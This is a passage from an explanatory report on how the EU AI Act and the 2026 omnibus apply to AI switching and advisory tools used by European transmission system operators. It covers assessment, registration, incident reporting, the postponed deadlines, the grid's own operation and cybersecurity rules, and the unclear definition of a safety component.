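For this category, Article 43 requires the provider to confirm through an internal assessment that the system meets the requirements. According to a recital to the omnibus, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses listed in Annex III. National market surveillance authorities can investigate and impose fines, but they do not approve a switching tool before a TSO uses it.

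European rules cover retraining more fully than NERC's cybersecurity standards, under which a new model file may not count as a change. The provider has to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", but this doesn't include changes it planned and documented in the original assessment. A vendor that retrains its model every month could therefore describe in advance how it will select the data and test each version, much as manufacturers do in change plans for medical devices. This would be better than unrecorded updates, but the vendor would still be judging its own plan.

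The Act also requires providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III to register in an EU database, but providers of critical infrastructure systems register at national level, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must register in the EU database instead, and a national authority can ask to see its reasoning. A company that decides its tool is not a safety component does not have to register it at either level.

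If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days. This rule covers a blackout caused by the switching tool but not the many occasions when an operator spots bad advice in time, though those would provide more evidence of how reliable the tool is.

### When the duties begin

These duties do not yet apply to grid companies. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028.

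The legislators' two main reasons were delays to the technical standards and to the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in development, so a vendor designing a switching tool now has no such standard for accuracy or human oversight. If the Commission publishes its guidance on monitoring systems after sale at its deadline of 2 September 2027, providers will have three months to use it.

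Systems put on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. Vendors may also keep selling copies of the same system. This spares TSOs from replacing working software, but it also rewards them for buying early and changing little. Grid models need regular updates because new wind farms and cables alter power flows. The omnibus does not settle whether retraining on new data is a change of "design", so a cautious company might put off a useful update.

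Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age. Several European transmission system operators are state-owned, and it is unclear whether they would count as public authorities for this purpose.

### What the grid's own rules add

The System Operation Guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, is the closest European counterpart to NERC's operations standards. It requires each transmission system operator (TSO) to monitor its grid in real time, calculate what would happen if a line or power plant failed, and prepare actions that would keep the grid secure. TSOs must also train and certify their control-room staff. The regulation has no provisions on AI, so a TSO has the same responsibilities whether a person, a conventional program or a trained model does the analysis.

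As in North America, a separate conventional calculation can therefore check an AI tool's proposals. By automating this check, the transmission system operator could reject most of the dangerous proposals before anyone disconnected a line.

The European Commission (2024) adopted the electricity cybersecurity code, Regulation 2024/1366, in March 2024. The code covers cyber risks to electricity flows between countries, but does not appear to contain any requirements specific to AI. Its protections can apply to the computers that run a model, but not to the quality of the model's advice. For an AI program that only looks for hackers, the code matters more than the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the Act does not classify tools used solely for cybersecurity as high-risk.

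It is unclear whether ACER, ENTSO-E or any national energy regulator in the EU issued guidance on AI in control rooms during 2025 and 2026. The Commission's short list of electricity examples is therefore the most specific European advice a TSO can readily consult, and it comes from officials explaining a general law rather than from people who run grids.

### Is a general law the right place to start?

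A general law gives vendors one set of duties, so a company that sells anomaly detectors to water, gas and electricity suppliers can use the same methods for documentation, logging and testing in each sector. The classification also has the same effect in every EU country, which is useful because a grid fault in one country can cut off customers in another. Legislators can require record-keeping without waiting for an accident in each sector. Sector bodies can add the technical detail later, once they know which tools companies want to use.

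In some industries, the EU has arranged for AI requirements to be added to the sector's own law. The omnibus removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act applies in full, and requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The omnibus does not require AI requirements to be added to the electricity grid codes, so their addition depends on whether the Commission, ACER and ENTSO-E choose to write them.

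The main objection to the law is that companies cannot tell which tools it covers. Legislators conceded part of this in 2026, when they wrote that the old definition of a safety component did not provide "the necessary clarity". The new definition is clearer about optimisation tools, but the Commission's examples are still inconsistent. Its draft includes detecting worn parts that need maintenance among the safety functions, but excludes one tool that predicts maintenance for roads and another that does so for gas pipelines.

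The Commission is also inconsistent about tools that infrastructure can function without. The Act's explanation, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but "are not necessary" for it to function. The Commission follows this when it treats a detector of heavy vehicles on weak bridges as high-risk, comparing it to an emergency button. But it says the system can function without the road maintenance predictor, and gives this as a reason not to classify the predictor as high-risk.

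The objection is weak for tools that operate equipment, since most of them would probably be high-risk under any interpretation. It is much stronger for tools that advise operators, which TSOs are also likely to adopt first. A company that wrongly classifies a tool as high-risk pays for documentation it didn't need, but one that wrongly decides a tool isn't high-risk may give its operators a poorly tested tool and discover the mistake only after an incident.

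The Commission could remove much of the doubt by asking what would happen if the operator followed the tool's worst plausible advice, and whether independent equipment would contain the result. The US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators use similar reasoning in their joint principles. Under this test, a demand forecaster backed by ample reserves would not be covered unless the TSO cut those reserves because it trusted the forecast. The drawback is that the vendor could no longer settle the classification alone, because it does not know how much reserve each customer keeps. The TSO would have to make the final decision and review it whenever it changed how it used the tool.
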